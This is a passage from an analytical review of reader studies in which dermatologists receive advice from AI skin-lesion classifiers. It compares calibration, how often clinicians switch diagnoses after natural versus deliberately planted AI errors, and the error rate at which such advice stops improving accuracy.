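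Researchers who want to imitate a real classifier need to know how confident it is on the images it gets wrong. Papers more often report the expected calibration error, which measures something else. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, define it by sorting predictions into $m$ groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_j - \text{conf}_j\bigr|$$

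Here $n_j$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $j$, with accuracy $\text{acc}_j$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_j$. A value of zero means that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Two classifiers can both have zero calibration error but differ in how confident they are when wrong. One might give 80% confidence to every image and be right on 80 of 100, so all 20 of its errors come with 80% confidence. Another might give 95% to half the images and 65% to the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It would also make 20 errors in 100, but about 17 or 18 of them would come with 65% confidence. A reader could use the second classifier's percentages, but not the first's, to spot doubtful advice.

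Calibration can be very good on familiar images. The classifier in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) had a calibration error of 0.022 on held-out HAM10000 images. Errors may also occur mostly at low confidence, as *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) reports for a classifier of non-dermoscopic images. But that classifier's scores for malignant lesions spanned the whole range from 0 to 1, so it must have given some cancers a low probability of malignancy.

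In two studies, classifiers were less well calibrated on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues degraded HAM10000 images with noise, blur, black corners and other changes. In every type of network tested, calibration error rose as the networks made more errors. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) moved a classifier from mainly dermoscopic images to smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a measure of performance that weights every diagnosis equally, fell from 74% to 55%, and its calibration deteriorated. In a separate test, the classifier was poor at recognising that an image showed a disease it had not been trained on.

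A real classifier can be as confident in a single error as in any planted one. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (2026), a study of three common skin conditions in emergency departments, found four misclassified images in its error analysis. One had a predicted probability of 1.00, so no confidence threshold could have caught it. General-purpose AI models have a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with a panel of dermatologists in 67% of the cases where it gave its highest confidence rating, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 47%. The models' confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the case.

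The Vienna swap therefore imitates reasonably well how a network fails on images unlike its training data, which is one of the failures Tschandl and colleagues wanted to simulate. It is less realistic for a well-calibrated network on familiar dermoscopic images, because it makes most errors look too certain.

### Switching after natural errors

In the study by Maron and colleagues, clinicians who had correctly diagnosed a dermoscopic image abandoned their diagnosis in 39% of cases (95% confidence interval 23% to 56%) when a real classifier's error contradicted it. In the study by Nätterdahl and colleagues, they did so in 15% of cases.

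Nätterdahl and colleagues give no count or interval for the 15%, and they don't say whether it includes changes between two benign diagnoses. Their tool was also trained mostly on labels that two dermatologists had agreed on, with pathology for only a quarter of the training cases. It may therefore repeat dermatologists' mistakes and give the same wrong answers as the assessors. The 15% doesn't include those cases.

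The gap between the 39% in the study by Maron and colleagues and the 14.4% that Küper and colleagues found with planted errors does not establish that planted errors understate the harm. The studies were similar in some respects. Unaided accuracy was 65.0% in one and 63.9% in the other, and both groups of dermatologists had heard that the AI was about 80% accurate. But the 12 dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues were co-authors of the paper, invited by the lead investigator. They chose between two answers, whereas the 223 dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues moved a slider and had to move it a long way before a change counted.

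These differences should affect both right and wrong advice, and the figures suggest they did. The table adds Wies and colleagues' published counts with explanations, and gives the rate of harmful switches divided by the rate of helpful ones. A ratio of 1 would mean clinicians accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice.

| Study | Errors | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Ratio |
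|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | Natural | 39% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Nätterdahl and colleagues | Natural | 15% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Wies and colleagues | Natural | 44% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Küper and colleagues | Planted | 14% | 10% | 1.43 |

The dermatologists in the study by Maron and colleagues followed wrong advice almost three times as often as those in the planted-error study, but they also followed right advice more than four times as often. Because they were more willing to take advice of any kind, their higher rate of following wrong advice is not evidence that the errors of real classifiers are especially persuasive.

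Judging by the ratios, clinicians even seem to have distinguished right from wrong advice better when the errors were natural. Lower confidence on natural errors could explain this. But the table includes only one planted-error study, and its slider cut-offs made corrections harder to achieve than losses. In the study by Micocci and colleagues, which also used planted errors, general practitioners abandoned at least 24 of 46 right diagnoses, a larger share than in any of the studies with natural errors. Differences between readers and tasks are large enough to hide any effect of how the errors arose.

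A fair test would show the same readers both real errors from one classifier and planted ones, on lesions about equally hard to diagnose without AI and with similar percentages on the screen. None of these studies did this.

### The error rate at which advice stops helping

If planted errors are more common than real ones, an experiment understates the net benefit of the advice. One remedy is to reweight the results. In the data from Küper and colleagues, right advice produced a net gain of 133 correct answers in 4,237 judgements, or 3.14 percentage points. Wrong advice produced a net loss of 79 in 1,115, or 7.09 points. If a share $e$ of the advice is wrong, the expected change in accuracy is

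$$3.14\,(1 - e) - 7.09\,e$$

and this is zero when

$$e = \frac{3.14}{3.14 + 7.09} \approx 0.31$$

| Share of advice that is wrong | Expected change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | +2.6 points |
| 10% | +2.1 points |
| 21%, as in the experiment | +1.0 point |
| 31% | 0 |
| 40% | −1.0 point |

By this calculation, a tool that is wrong less than 31% of the time makes these dermatologists more accurate on average. The calculation assumes that dermatologists would treat advice the same way whatever the error rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Maron and colleagues gave dermatologists their results halfway through the assisted part of the study. The dermatologists switched in 38% of disagreements before this feedback and 49% after it. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that even one round of feedback can change how people use advice.

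If readers come to trust a better tool and accept both right and wrong advice twice as often, the break-even point stays the same because the gain and the loss both roughly double. It moves only if the two rates change in different proportions. In the study by Maron and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that dermatologists corrected rose from 39% to 52% after the feedback. The published counts imply that they abandoned about two of every five right answers both before and after. That would be an improvement, but the evidence is only about five images per dermatologist in each half.

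A bigger problem is that the planted errors happened to fall on harder lesions, which only 51% of dermatologists diagnosed correctly at first, compared with 67% for the rest. If the wrong advice had fallen on lesions as easy as the others and dermatologists had abandoned the same 14.4% of their right answers, the loss would have been about 9.5 points instead of 7.1, and the break-even error rate would have dropped to 25%. If all the lesions had been as hard as the altered ones, the break-even rate would have risen to about 40%.

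The break-even point is about 40% using the figures from Maron and colleagues, and near 70% using the medians from Yamamura and colleagues, because the wrong advice in that study fell mainly on cases that the residents had already got wrong. The figure from Küper and colleagues is uncertain, since a margin of 7 percentage points around the switch rate, as in the section on counting the harm, would allow a break-even point anywhere from about 23% to 47%.

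The calculation also gives every answer the same weight. If an abandoned diagnosis costs patients five times as much on average as a correction benefits them, the break-even error rate falls to

$$\frac{3.14}{3.14 + 5 \times 7.09} \approx 8\%$$

The factor of five is invented, and a better one can't be estimated from the published counts. The 31% figure therefore illustrates how the result depends on the error rate, but hospitals should not treat it as a safety limit for a real tool.

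### Stress test or sample of real errors

The best argument for planting errors is that real classifiers rarely make the most serious ones. DERM missed about 7 cancers among 353 biopsied lesions, and only one of the seven was a melanoma. At that rate, researchers would need about 2,500 biopsied lesions to collect 50 missed cancers for a reader study. By planting errors, they can include as many missed melanomas as the study needs and test failures that haven't happened yet, such as those that might follow a software update or a new camera. The rate of planted errors is not a forecast of how often the classifier will fail in practice.

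A drop in readers' accuracy after confident, random errors on clear-cut lesions shows what could happen if a classifier failed in that way. It doesn't forecast how many patients a particular tool will harm in a year. To estimate that, researchers need the tool's own errors on lesions seen at the clinic, along with the percentages it actually displays.

Sampling real errors also has drawbacks. The difficulty of the lesions can distort the results, and the sample soon becomes outdated. The older network and PanDerm differed by more than 15 percentage points in accuracy on the same task, so errors sampled from one may be a poor guide to the other's. The sample may also not generalize to other physicians or patients. Most of the physicians whom Anriot and colleagues tested were French, and Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*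 (2026) notes that darker skin was underrepresented among the patients.

Researchers can show participants more of a tool's real errors without inventing any, as Xu and colleagues did when they fixed how many each lay participant saw. Researchers who do this then have to weight the results back to the tool's normal error rate, with the same uncertainties as in the break-even calculation.

As a compromise, researchers can plant errors that imitate real ones. They run the classifier on a large set of lesions with known diagnoses and record which diagnoses it confuses, how often, and what percentages it gives. They then assign wrong diagnoses in the same proportions, copying the percentages from real errors of the same kind. A melanoma would usually be labeled a nevus by a modest margin, and only occasionally a dermatofibroma at 62%. The lesions chosen for wrong advice should also be about as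 hard for unaided readers as those the classifier gets wrong.

Researchers can test how well planted errors imitate the classifier's real errors by including some of the real ones in the same sessions. If readers abandon right answers about equally often after both, researchers can use planted errors with more confidence. The test needs many cases, because distinguishing a switch rate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 290 usable cases of each kind, even before allowing for repeated answers from the same reader.
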